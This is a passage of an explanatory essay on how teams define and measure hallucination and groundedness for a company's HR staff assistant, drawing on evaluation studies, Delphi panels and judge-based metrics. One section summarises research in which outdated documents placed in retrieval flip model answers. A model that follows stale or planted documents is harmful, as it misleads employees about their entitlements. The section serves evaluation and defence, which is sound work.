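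A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5 has a hallucination rate of 50%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 68 has a rate of 15%, although it makes more than twice as many false statements. Something like this may explain why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the three lowest rates on the benchmark's page, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model there with 79% of answers correct, isn't among those three.

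A company choosing a model for the staff assistant should probably give more weight to a test like Vectara's, because the assistant is supposed to answer from documents. AA-Omniscience becomes more relevant when the search finds nothing and the model must either guess or decline to answer. Neither benchmark would detect an answer based on last year's policy.

### From a word to a measurement

Social scientists have dealt with this problem for decades, because people also mean different things by "democracy" and "ideology". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of AI should borrow their methods. They adapt a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, which has four levels:

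1. The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a word. For "hallucination", it includes all five answers about leave in the table above.
2. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, tied to something observable. An example is "a statement about a company rule that the retrieved passages don't support". The definition also has to settle how to count, such as whether an answer with three of these statements counts once or three times.
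3. The *measurement instruments* are the tools and procedures that apply the definition. They could be written instructions for HR reviewers, the prompt for a model judge, or a rule for adding up the results.
4. The *measurements* are the labels and scores that come out.

The vocabulary differs slightly from that of van der Maden and colleagues, who call the procedure "measurement". Their "construct" could refer to either of the top two levels, so two people can agree on a construct and still mean different things by it.

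Wallach and colleagues' main complaint is that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their example is StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping. The crowdworkers for both had only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so they had to rely on their own ideas. They might disagree, for instance, about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. The manager and the engineer had the same trouble with their twenty answers.

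Writing down the second level lets people who aren't engineers challenge it. If the definition exists only inside a judge's prompt and a scoring script, HR may never learn that outdated rules don't count as errors, whereas they could quickly object to a written sentence saying so. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, this separates the conceptual debate (is this the right thing to measure?) from the operational debate (does the instrument measure it properly?). HR, employees and management can all take part in the conceptual debate, while the operational one will mostly involve engineers.

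This is a sensible argument, but it comes from a position paper that doesn't test whether separating the two debates brings more people into them. The debates also affect each other. Wallach and colleagues note that teams often revise a definition once they find out what applying it would require.

Sometimes people agree on what to measure and disagree only about how to measure it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how Vectara found limitations in current hallucination detectors and built a second leaderboard around a model judge that draws on a pool of human-labelled examples. Both leaderboards measure whether a text is faithful to its source, so someone who prefers one may still accept the other's definition of faithfulness.

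### Checking that the number means what people think

An instrument is *valid* to the extent that it measures what its users think it measures. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for validity. Applied to a score for unsupported statements, they might look like this:

| Kind of validity | A check for the staff assistant |
|---|---|
| Face | Do HR and a few employees find the definition and the labels reasonable? |
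| Content | Does the definition cover what matters, including omitted exceptions? |
| Convergent | Do the judge's scores match careful labels from HR on the same answers? |
| Discriminant | Does the score differ from a measure of something else, such as length? |
| Hypothesis | Does the score confirm something already known, such as more unsupported statements when the search finds nothing? |
| Predictive | Do the answers that score badly lead to more corrections from HR? |
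| Consequential | What happens once people act on the score? Does the assistant start declining everything? |

A team doesn't need all seven for an internal tool. Comparing the judge with HR's labels and testing one thing everybody already knows would catch many of the problems.

Norman and colleagues give a good example of a score failing the hypothesis check. They collected answers to 64 questions on politics and medicine from human experts and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and scored both sets with twelve automated metrics. The experts' answers served as the truth, so the experts should have had better hallucination scores than the model. But in medicine, the physician scored considerably worse.

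The metrics penalised answers that were dense with factual claims and had few references. The physician's answers averaged 14.93 on claim density, compared with 4.97 for the model, and contained no references. Doctors don't cite sources when they talk to patients, and when the researchers pressed the physician to name one, the physician said "med school".

This involved one physician, so it reveals little about doctors in general. But it shows that the score measured a style of writing. An experienced HR officer who answers leave questions from memory would probably score badly too.

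Validity also depends on whose meaning of a concept is used. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, quotes Adcock and Collier's warning that when a concept has several competing meanings, a measure's validity may differ for each one. The same score can be a valid measure of what the engineer fears but a poor measure of what the manager fears.

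### What a definition leaves unsettled

Suppose the manager accepts the engineer's definition of a hallucination as a statement that the retrieved passages don't support. The manager relabels the three correct guesses as hallucinations, removes that label from the answer based on last year's policy, and corrects the label for the misread passage. They now agree on 19 answers out of 20, and kappa rises from 0.42 to 0.90.

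The remaining mismatch, over the wrong room number, is a dispute about severity. Reiter objects that most research on hallucination treats every case as equal. If software summarising a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the error could affect treatment, but the same error about the patient's wife probably won't. Reiter concludes that a system with more hallucinations can be preferable if fewer of them do damage. A staff assistant that gets eight room numbers wrong is better than one that gets three leave limits wrong, though a plain count of errors would rank them the other way round.

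Recording severity makes the count more useful, but people still have to agree on the ratings. An employee may rate five lost days of leave a 4, while the finance director rates the same loss a 2. Both understand what happened, but no definition will make their ratings match because they have different things to lose.

The room number matters less to the manager than the false limit from last year's policy. That limit is exactly the kind of error the manager feared, but under the agreed definition it no longer counts as a hallucination, while three correct answers do. If the release depends on the hallucination score, the manager has given up something important by agreeing to this definition, and the high kappa does not show it.

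A clear definition can end a dispute about words, but it doesn't end a conflict of interests and can make one harder to see. People sometimes fight over a definition because it affects their interests. A vendor, for example, might sincerely prefer the engineer's definition and also benefit from it, since it makes the customer responsible for outdated documents.

One way to tell the difference is to give the two ideas separate names, such as "unsupported statements" and "wrong rules", and offer to count both. The dispute was about the word if this settles it, and about priorities if people start arguing over which count can delay the release.

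This claim rests mostly on reasoning. Wallach and colleagues (2024) say that understanding a problem better does not automatically lead to better policy, which they present as a general lesson from the social sciences. The example of the twenty answers shows that people can agree on a definition without agreeing on priorities, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Standards and tastes

Some disagreements don't need settling. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 professional creatives to judge AI-generated adverts, brand images, product videos, web pages and app designs. The reviewers chose between pairs of outputs, explained their choices, and rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the instructions, how usable it would be to a professional, and how attractive it was. They made about 15,000 judgements in total.

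The reviewers agreed more about whether an output followed the instructions than about whether it was attractive. They also largely agreed about checkable faults such as unreadable text. Once the outputs were technically sound, the reviewers' choices depended increasingly on personal preference. One reviewer called an advert "editorial and stylish", and another thought the same image looked cheap.

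Low agreement between reviewers isn't always a problem. Kendall's W measures how similarly people rank things, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. For web pages, it fell from 0.484 for first ideas to 0.333 for nearly finished designs. By then all four models averaged between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5, so the reviewers thought all the pages were good but disagreed about which was best. For adverts, W rose from 0.345 to 0.549 over the same stages, as reviewers paid more attention to checkable things such as typography.

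Hopkins and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each model at each stage, and more than half of the 60 values were below 0.2. Differences in taste may explain only part of this. One model's outputs may be so similar in quality that reviewers have little to agree about, and a vague rating scale would also lower alpha. Hopkins and colleagues treat agreement itself as the sign of a shared standard, so the reviewers' written reasons are better evidence that taste was involved. Each type of work also had only five reviewers, and adverts differ from instructions for booking leave, which people have to follow.

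Still, the distinction is useful for the staff assistant. The company needs a shared standard for whether an answer gives the correct limit, but whether it opens with a greeting is mostly taste, and Hopkins and colleagues advise letting users steer the system in such cases. The company could also offer a setting for short or full answers instead of trying to agree on an ideal length.

An answer's length is more than a matter of taste when it changes what people do. If employees miss the five-day limit because it is in the fourth paragraph, the answer is flawed, even if some of them enjoy the detail. The team can check this by showing a few employees the long answer and asking how many days they can carry over.

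## Running the sessions in which groups settle on criteria

Once people know which of their disputes are about words, they still have to choose what to measure. Most teams presumably do this in meetings, but few have published what happened. Two accounts give enough detail for other teams to copy the sessions. One describes a short workshop at IBM, and the other describes three longer workshops at an American university.

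### From questions to metrics at IBM

*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at IBM chose criteria for a "mitigator", a small model that rewrites another model's harmful or biased answers. Seven people attended: three researchers in human-computer interaction, two project executives and two software developers. The main workshop was held online and lasted 60 minutes.

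1. The team worked with three personas: an end user, a developer of the mitigator and a project leader.
2. People split into breakout rooms, one for each persona. The developers took the developer, the executives took the project leader, and the HCI researchers took the end user.
3. Each room listed the questions its persona might ask about the mitigator's output.
4. The rooms shared their questions, and together the team turned them into metrics. For example, "Does the mitigator effectively address the risks/harms mentioned?" became "competence".
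5. The facilitator compiled the main metrics, and the team voted on a final set in a later session.

They ended up with five:

| Metric | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Judgements free from favouritism, discrimination, self-interest or prejudice |
| Faithfulness | How much of the original answer's meaning the rewrite keeps |
| Relevance | How well the answer helps the user complete a task or make a decision |
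| Competence | How well the rewrite removes the harms in the original |
| Business utility | The practical value of the output in real decisions |

These are constructs, since none of them comes with a way of counting anything. But starting from questions is a good idea, because a project executive can easily say what they want to know about a product and may have no idea which metric to use.

The obvious weakness is that staff stood in for the end users. The developers and executives were playing people like themselves, but the HCI researchers had to guess what users would care about. Candello and colleagues later had 57 employees of the same company judge the mitigator's answers, and the employees cared about things the vote had missed. They lost trust in answers with grammatical mistakes, sarcasm or a chatty voice, and they wanted complete answers. The team therefore added tone, completeness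 and coherence to its criteria. Even these 57 weren't typical of the public, as 49 of them had experience with AI.

One participant also said, "If it isn't relevant, fairness doesn't help." A list of five metrics can't express that kind of priority.

The researchers measured business utility with a single open question at the end, which asked whether the approach helped to minimise AI's negative impacts. That question is much closer to measuring competence than practical value in decisions. An executive who had argued for business utility would have won the vote, but the questionnaire would not have measured what they wanted.

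### Three workshops for a teaching chatbot

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) follows three developers building a chatbot to advise university instructors on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 and observed it for 70.8 hours, which makes the account more reliable than interviews about events that people only partly remember.

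The developers first drafted criteria from advice they found online, and decided that the result was too generic. They then held three workshops of 90 minutes, each with two paid experts. The experts included teaching consultants, education researchers and professors. Each workshop had four steps:

1. The developers explained the project, what the criteria were for, and how a model judge would apply them.
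2. The experts read the draft criteria, discussed them, and edited them in a shared document.
3. The developers showed them chatbot outputs next to the judge's scores and asked whether the criteria captured anything meaningful.
4. The experts used the chatbot themselves.

The third step seems to have been the most useful. The experts began to understand the judge's role only when they saw its scores with explanations. They noticed where they disagreed with its scores, then clarified the wording, adjusted the scales and added context. The fourth step revealed usability problems but led to no major changes in the criteria.

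The experts kept confusing judging the chatbot with judging the criteria. One said it took "a minute" to work out which one they were meant to be evaluating. If an HR officer reads the reply "please contact HR" and says that the chatbot should have answered the question, that is a complaint about the chatbot and doesn't help to fix the criteria. It would help if the officer said that the reply shouldn't have scored full marks.

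During the workshop, the experts could change wording but couldn't see whether the judge's scores changed too, so they made only minor edits. One asked to be able to change a few words live and see the new rating. Another found the process "a bit intense" and would have liked to receive the criteria beforehand.

Live editing would help, but it can make model judges more consistent without bringing them closer to human judgment. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested the effect of clarifying a rubric's wording without checking it against human labels. The model judges agreed more with one another, though not on every dataset, while their agreement with humans changed by less than 0.01. A team that edits a criterion until the scores stabilize may therefore wrongly think it has captured what HR means, so it needs to compare the new scores with HR's own labels.

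The last problem came after the workshops. The developers asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, which meant reading a whole conversation, deciding which criteria applied, and justifying each rating. The experts found this tedious, so the developers took over, reasoning that they had by then learned how the experts would apply the criteria. Maybe they had, but one of them had earlier said, "We are not experts in this domain." The team also adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the ratings of both experts and developers, so the standard partly reflected the developers' own preferences.

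The study covered only one team, and observation ended before the chatbot's long-term use. The workshops involved only teaching experts, and the person who set the project's goals met the developers separately each week, so management, users and engineers never had to negotiate in one room. The study is therefore good evidence about drafting criteria with experts but weak on settling disputes between groups.

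### When every answer passes

The chatbot team also considered dropping criteria that nearly every answer met. "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important," the technical lead said.

This makes sense for the team's purpose of comparing its own chatbot with a general GPT model, because a criterion that both pass can't help to choose between them. Including such a criterion in an average can even make a difference look smaller. Suppose two versions of the staff assistant score 60 and 80 for helpfulness and both score 100 for protecting confidential documents. Averaging the two criteria gives 80 and 90, which halves the gap.

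An employer who fears a leak wants the assistant to score perfectly, and wants to know if the score later drops. If the group removes the criterion because the assistant passes, the evaluation will no longer detect a drop.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the assistant answers 200 test questions without a leak. If it leaks with probability $p$ on each question, the chance of seeing no leaks at all is

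$$(1-p)^{200}$$

If the assistant leaks on a fraction $p$ of questions, the chance of seeing no leaks in 200 questions only falls to 5% when $p$ reaches about 1.5%. So the team can't confidently rule out a leak rate of one in 67, which could mean 15 leaks a month if staff ask 1,000 questions. Perhaps none of the 200 questions gave the assistant a reason to open a confidential document, so it would be sensible to ask harder ones.

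The engineers and the employer can both get what they need if the team takes the criterion out of the average and reports it separately. The team should drop the criterion altogether only if the group that feared the failure agrees.

### What software can take over

Software can do the clerical work in these sessions. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. A team describes its application and users, and the tool generates personas and test questions in their style. The team picks ready-made criteria or writes its own. The tool then collects the application's answers, and a model suggests labels for them. A human reviewer has to select a label instead of just clicking "approve".

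Three model judges then score the answers. The tool counts a judge only if its labels match the human ones with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) above 0.5, and gives no automatic score if none of the three qualifies. That threshold is low, because random guessing would score about 0.5 on a yes-or-no criterion with equal numbers of each label. Teams can choose a stricter threshold and probably should.

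GovTech tried the tool for three weeks on four applications: bots for finance claims, HR and procurement, and a general staff assistant. Eight testers, one to three on each application, generated about 180 questions and reviewed about 40 answers by hand. Six filled in a questionnaire, and five of those said the tool helped them evaluate more efficiently.

The testers also found the generated questions unrealistic, because the tool produced as many odd ones as typical ones. By default, 70% of the questions are now typical ones that the documents cover, and only 5% are odd ones that the documents don't cover.

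Tan and colleagues say that the pilot didn't compare the tool with manual evaluation or check whether the evaluations were correct. It also didn't test agreement between groups. The tool checks a judge against the labels someone has given the answers, so if an engineer did the labelling, the judges that qualify will be the ones that assess answers as an engineer would.

This matters more for some criteria than for others. In a separate experiment, two people labelled the same 108 answers on 14 criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.666 on whether an answer was well structured but only 0.317 on whether it was specific or generic. A tool that collected labels from only one of them would have hidden their disagreement, and Tan and colleagues say that several annotators would be better.

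### Voting and talking it out

The quickest way to decide which criteria to keep is to vote. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted to keep or delete each marking item and suggested changes to the wording. Items with at least two votes to keep them stayed. Voting works well when the voters know roughly the same things, but the groups around the staff assistant know different things and vary in size.

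Imagine that three managers, three engineers, two employees and one HR officer vote on which criteria the evaluation needs:

| Criterion | Managers (3) | Engineers (3) | Employees (2) | HR (1) | Total (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States no rule that isn't in the documents | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Is polite | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Doesn't send people to HR needlessly | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Search finds the right passage | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
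| Gives the exceptions that apply to the person asking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A simple majority drops the criterion on exceptions, although the only person who could reliably notice a missing exception voted to keep it. Requiring 80% is worse, because a high threshold favours criteria that nobody minds. It leaves only the criteria on invented rules and politeness, and drops the one on needless referrals, even though both employees wanted it.

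Any threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. In *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026), 42 panellists voted once, anonymously, on criteria for AI advice in intensive care. An item passed if 70% of them called it necessary, and 21 of the 24 items passed. "Next-step planning" received 29 votes (69.0%), one vote short, though the steering committee also thought it overlapped with other items. No patients took part, because the criteria were for advice to clinicians.

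The other familiar option is to talk until everyone can live with the result, but then the most senior or most stubborn person may win. In the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, one team took the option that people rejected least.

Some structure helps these sessions. In *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, a committee used the nominal group technique, in which people usually write down ideas alone before they discuss and rank them. Seven senior clinicians proposed metrics within their specialties, then merged the overlapping ones at a roundtable. Two LLM specialists were responsible for making sure the metrics could be measured. This division of labour also suits the staff assistant. HR and employees can propose criteria, and engineers can say whether a criterion is measurable without also deciding whether it is important.

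### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method is meant to keep the benefits of group discussion without letting a few people dominate. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the group answered, and can then change their answers in another round. The rounds end when agreement reaches a threshold set in advance. According to *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), anonymity is intended to reduce dominance, and repeated rounds to let people refine their views. The panel behind *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) chose Delphi for much the same reason and needed three scoring rounds.

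*A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of work with a mixed panel. The researchers wanted standard ways to test robots, with or without AI, that steer a wire through a patient's arteries to remove a clot from the brain. The 22 panellists were mostly academics and clinicians, with three people from industry and two patient representatives. They answered three rounds of questions between May and September 2024. The researchers closed each question that reached 80% agreement and repeated the others in the next round, showing the current percentage and any new options that panellists had suggested.

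They settled on two classes of metric. Tests on simulators and lab models use technical measures, such as how far the instrument strays from its path. Tests in living subjects use clinical outcomes. Robertshaw and colleagues say somebody needs to find out how well the lab measurements predict complications in patients. The staff assistant's team likewise needs to find out how well a search score predicts what happens to the employee.

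One charity representative declined to join the panel because the questionnaire was too technical, although the charity contributed to the final statement. An HR officer faced with a form about recall and F1 might decline too, so the form should describe failures in ordinary language.

The level of support also depends on how a team counts people who don't know. Robertshaw and colleagues left "unsure" answers out of the calculation, while Yeh and colleagues counted a missing rating as a vote against. Suppose the five people who didn't vote for the exceptions in the table above didn't know enough about part-time contracts. Support is then 4 out of 4 under the first rule and 4 out of 9 under the second. Leaving them out seems fairer for specialised criteria, provided the team also reports how many people had an opinion.

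More Delphi rounds may not change many minds, and the method seems better at revealing which disagreements are real than at removing them. The panel for *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) rated 48 statements about education, which the researchers used to assess language models. By the second round, the panel agreed on 29, including all seven about how people learn but none of the four about emotions. The researchers added concrete examples for the third round, and the panel agreed on two more statements, but 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same.

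Studies differ on how much agreement counts as consensus. *A study protocol for international consensus guidelines on music therapy* notes that thresholds vary from 51% to 100%, and *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* cites a review of 100 Delphi studies in which the median was 75%. A team should set its threshold before anyone votes, or people will pick the one that keeps their favourite criterion.

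*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* also warns that defining consensus only by numbers can suppress dissent. In a company, the easiest protection is to show the votes by group, as in the table, and to discuss any criterion that a whole group wants before dropping it. Anonymity is only partial when a comment's content suggests who wrote it. If there is only one HR officer, for example, participants can probably guess who wrote a long comment about part-time contracts.

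### Giving one person the decision

A team can skip most of this process by appointing one person to decide. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, recommend that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", who can listen to others but has the final word on quality. The advice appears in Husain's collection of the course's common questions, *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, in the entry on how many people should label outputs (hamel.dev, *Q*, 2025).

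Husain and Shankar argue that relying on one expert avoids labelling conflicts, and that a committee can paralyse a project. If a company thinks it needs five experts to judge one interaction, they suggest, the product may be trying to do too much. They allow exceptions for larger organisations and for products that cover several domains or cultures. An earlier guide by Husain, *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results* (2024), suggests that the expert answer yes or no to whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and write a critique explaining why.

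Much of this is appealing. The university's experts got tired after a few conversations, and most companies won't pay for three workshops. For a small product with one obvious expert, a quick decision is probably more useful than a perfect list of criteria months later.

Appointing one judge removes the record of a disagreement without resolving it. The two people who labelled GovTech's 108 answers had quite different ideas of what "specific" meant. Making one of them the only judge would have produced consistent labels, but the other would still have thought many of them were wrong.

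An expert also can't see every failure. The HR officer knows whether a leave rule is correct, but that knowledge makes it hard to tell whether a new employee would understand the answer. The officer has interests too. Someone who gets thirty needless emails a day will care a lot about avoiding referrals, while someone who worries about being blamed for a wrong answer may prefer them. A junior HR officer may also struggle to impose a decision when the finance director disagrees.

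Husain and Shankar's advice comes from teaching and project work, and none of the studies here compared having one person decide with having a group decide. So it's hard to say how often these problems outweigh the time saved.

One compromise is to assign each criterion to people who are able to judge it. In *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer*, the researchers agreed on four criteria after feedback from a patient group. Five patient raters judged whether the answers were clear. One senior specialist judged whether they were correct, complete and harmless, so no committee had to decide whether a medical claim was true.

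The evaluation of the staff assistant could work the same way. All the groups should have a say in which criteria go on the list, because that is where their interests differ. After that, HR can decide alone whether a particular answer gives the wrong leave rule, and a few employees can decide whether the answer makes sense.

### An agenda for the staff assistant

This agenda borrows from the procedures above and tries to avoid their problems, but nobody has tested the combination. The agenda assumes two people each from management, HR and engineering, plus two employees, one of whom works part-time. The facilitator shouldn't be anyone's boss. Negotiations with the vendor are better held separately.

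A week before the meeting, the facilitator sends everyone the list of feared failures and no more than eight draft criteria in plain language. Everyone also spends a few days asking the assistant their own questions. The university team left this step until last, when the experts had little time to act on what they found. If the groups have already labelled twenty answers, the facilitator brings ten to the meeting and holds back the rest.

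| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The facilitator explains that the group is judging the criteria, works through one answer as practice, and puts up two sheets, "problems with the assistant" and "problems with the criteria". |
| 10–25 | Each group names the failure it would most regret leaving out, and a question it would want the evaluation to answer. Nobody proposes metrics yet. |
| 25–60 | People apply the draft criteria to the ten answers and compare their verdicts with the model judge's. They edit the wording, and an engineer reruns the judge. |
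| 60–70 | Everyone privately marks each criterion as necessary, useful, unnecessary or "I can't judge this". |
| 70–90 | The facilitator shows the results by group. People discuss only the criteria that split them, and agree who will rate answers on each one. |

The 35 minutes of editing need the most preparation, because the engineer must have the judge ready to run. Suppose one draft criterion is "the answer is complete", and the judge gives full marks to "Full-time staff carry over five days" as a reply to a part-timer. HR changes the criterion to "the answer gives the rule that applies to the person asking". The engineer reruns the judge and the score stays the same, because the judge is given the question but not the person's contract type. The group would have to add each person's contract type to the test. If it had only edited a document, it might not have discovered this for weeks.

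After the meeting, the engineer runs the edited criteria on the ten answers that the facilitator held back and compares the scores with HR's labels. If they don't match, the wording needs more work, even if everyone at the meeting liked it. The facilitator also shows a few answers to five employees who weren't there and asks what they dislike, since IBM's vote missed tone and completeness.

A second private vote a week later is enough for a small company. It should cover only the criteria still in dispute, with an example answer for each. If a criterion still divides the groups after that, another round probably won't help, and the team should write down who wants it and why.

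Finally, HR needs to set aside time for rating. hamel.dev suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, which is realistic for short answers about leave but would be optimistic for long conversations. If HR can't keep up, the engineers should try cutting the number of answers before taking over the rating themselves.

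## Choosing a measure that every group can accept

A session can end in agreement on a measure that nobody particularly wanted. The best account comes from P15, a researcher who worked on case management software at a large organisation, in a conversation with van der Maden and colleagues.

P15 held what she called a "disambiguation session", in which she asked her colleagues what they meant and found they were talking about "completely different things". The designers, the product managers and some "technical people" meant the user's experience. P15 and the AI engineers meant "something very different", though van der Maden and colleagues don't report what. Technical staff were on both sides, so a person's job title would have been a poor guide to what they meant.

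"Eventually we just landed on groundedness," P15 said. The product managers found it the easiest option to understand because it could be put as one question: "is the answer provided grounded in the documents that the customers provided?" It was also the option "they were rejecting the least". Relevance was less acceptable because colleagues said it was "too hard to measure".

The product managers started out talking about the user's experience but ended up with a measure that doesn't cover it. That may still have been progress, since P15 also described teams that launch without evaluating at all. But this is one person's account of one team, and it doesn't show whether the product improved. P15 later couldn't get anyone to say what should happen after a groundedness score of 0.5.

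### Calculating groundedness

The simplest version of groundedness is a fraction:

$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{statements that the retrieved passages support}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}$$

Ragas, a popular toolkit for evaluating RAG products, calls this faithfulness. According to Ragas' *Faithfulness* page, a model judge splits the answer into separate statements and checks whether each one follows from the passages. The software then divides the number of supported statements by the total. The original prompt, published in *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), also instructs the judge to explain each verdict briefly before giving it.

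Suppose the staff assistant's search returns this passage: "Full-time staff may carry over up to five days of unused leave, which they must take by 31 March." The judge splits the assistant's answer into four statements:

| Statement in the answer | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|
| Full-time staff can carry over unused leave | Yes |
| The limit is five days | Yes |
| They must take the days by 31 March | Yes |
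| A manager has to approve the request | No |

Three of the four have support, so the score is 0.75. Managers may well have to approve these requests, but the passage doesn't mention it.

Other tools score the same answer differently. The judge prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question-answering tools in companies, gives half credit for partial support. If another passage said that managers approve some kinds of leave, the score could rise to 3.5/4, or 0.875. Microsoft offers one evaluator that rates groundedness from 1 to 5 and another that returns only pass or fail.

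Even the meaning of "grounded" varies. Microsoft's guidance on RAG gives an example in which a source mentions Einstein and quantum mechanics separately, and a response claims that Einstein developed quantum mechanics. Microsoft calls this response grounded but incorrect. Under Ragas' rule it isn't grounded, because the claim doesn't follow from the source.

P15's team had a similar ambiguity. The question that won over the product managers was about the customers' documents, but P15 described using a model judge to check whether answers were "grounded in the retrieved information". A correct guess after a failed search agrees with the customers' documents but isn't grounded in the retrieved information.

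The team also needs a rule for sentences that don't state a fact about the subject. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran Ragas' metric on twenty answers he had labelled by hand. All twenty scored below 1, including the five he considered free of unsupported claims. The metric treated advice and "I don't have that information" as unsupported statements. A staff assistant could lose marks for honestly saying that the documents don't cover contractors, so the judge should leave such sentences out of the count.

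### How far to trust the judge

Human and model judgments differ most on partial support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human labels with those of GPT-4o on answers from 45 entries to a research competition. The labels were identical 56% of the time when people worked from scratch and 72% when they edited existing labels. Another person who reviewed the disputed cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first human judge.

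A common borderline case is an answer that makes the source sound firmer than it is. In Mohammadi's test, a model turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat statement that the required score was 6.5. The HR equivalent would be turning "managers normally approve this" into "managers approve this".

The number of these errors found depends on the judge. Mohammadi told two models to answer only from the supplied material and counted how often they added or strengthened a claim when the material covered the question. One judge found this in 2% and 8% of the two models' answers, while a stronger judge found it in 17% and 19% of the same answers. The pilot had only 30 test cases and one human labeller, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But a company that upgrades its judge could easily see its groundedness score fall even though the assistant hasn't changed, so it should rescore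 some old answers with the new judge before blaming anyone.

### Perfect scores for bad answers

The outdated answer that ten days of leave carry over scores a perfect 1.0, because the passage from last year's policy supports it.

This could be a common failure if old documents stay in the search index. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or platform policy had reversed. Giving models an outdated document flipped 30% of answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. With a prompt to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

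The staff assistant has that kind of instruction, "answer only from the passages provided", to make it less likely to invent rules. The instruction probably also makes outdated rules more dangerous. The assistant is in a worse position than the models in the experiment because it couldn't have learned this company's current leave limit from its training data.

Putting a date on each document helped only modestly. The larger models switched to the right answer almost every time when the prompt stated the date the old evidence stopped applying. If HR needs to keep an old policy in the index, it should therefore mark the policy with its expiry date.

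An answer can also score 1.0 while containing very little information. "The company has rules on carrying over leave" is true and supported by the documents, but the employee still has to email HR. An answer that leaves out the exception for part-time staff can score 1.0 too. Microsoft's documentation compares groundedness to precision and uses a separate measure, response completeness, for recall, which is whether the response includes all the important information.

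A groundedness target therefore rewards short answers. Deleting the sentence about the manager's approval raises the example's score from 0.75 to 1.0, and deleting two more sentences leaves it there. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which tested memory systems for AI agents, attributes part of an improvement in groundedness to less wordy answers. Brevity wasn't the whole explanation, because the two systems that made fewer than three claims per answer also did better on their core claims alone, with 82.3% and 79.3% grounded, compared with 76.7% and 75.8% for the two wordier systems. Users who dislike long answers may welcome shorter ones, but shortening becomes a problem when it removes the sentence about the deadline.

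### How FACTS Grounding treats evasive answers

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, gives no credit for an answer that avoids the question. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe its 1,719 tasks, each of which has a document, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. Model judges make two decisions about each response:

1. Does it adequately address the request? If it doesn't, it is "ineligible".
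2. Does the supplied material support every claim that needs support? A single unsupported claim fails the whole response.

A response counts as accurate only if it passes both tests. In one example, the user asks for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document fully supports this response, but the response gives no reasons, so the benchmark marks it as inaccurate.

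The original version used three judges and disqualified a response only if all three found it ineligible, which removed only the worst ones. Disqualification lowered the nine models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points, and the top two models swapped places. These changes are small, but a vendor whose contract depended on groundedness would have more reason to make its answers evasive. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second version keeps the same approach with two newer judges.

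The all-or-nothing rule can also produce a very different score from the fraction. If 100 answers each contain one unsupported statement out of four, their average groundedness is 0.75, but none would pass in FACTS. If 75 answers are fully supported and 25 are entirely unsupported, the average is still 0.75, but 75 would pass.

FACTS doesn't solve the problem of outdated policies. Its instructions rule out outside knowledge even when that knowledge conflicts with the document, so a complete and faithful answer from last year's policy would pass both checks.

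Its results give P15's colleagues some support on relevance. When Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges with human labels, the best prompts reached a macro F1 of 0.70 to 0.71 on grounding but only 0.55 to 0.61 on whether a response addressed the request. Es and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023, when their metric matched people's choices in 95% of comparisons on faithfulness and 78% on relevance. The faithfulness comparisons were easier, though, because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the source.

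So relevance was probably harder for software to measure, at least with the models of the time. That's a weak reason to drop it from a staff assistant's evaluation, because an employee who has just asked about leave can say in a few seconds whether the reply answered the question.

### Why the least rejected option can win

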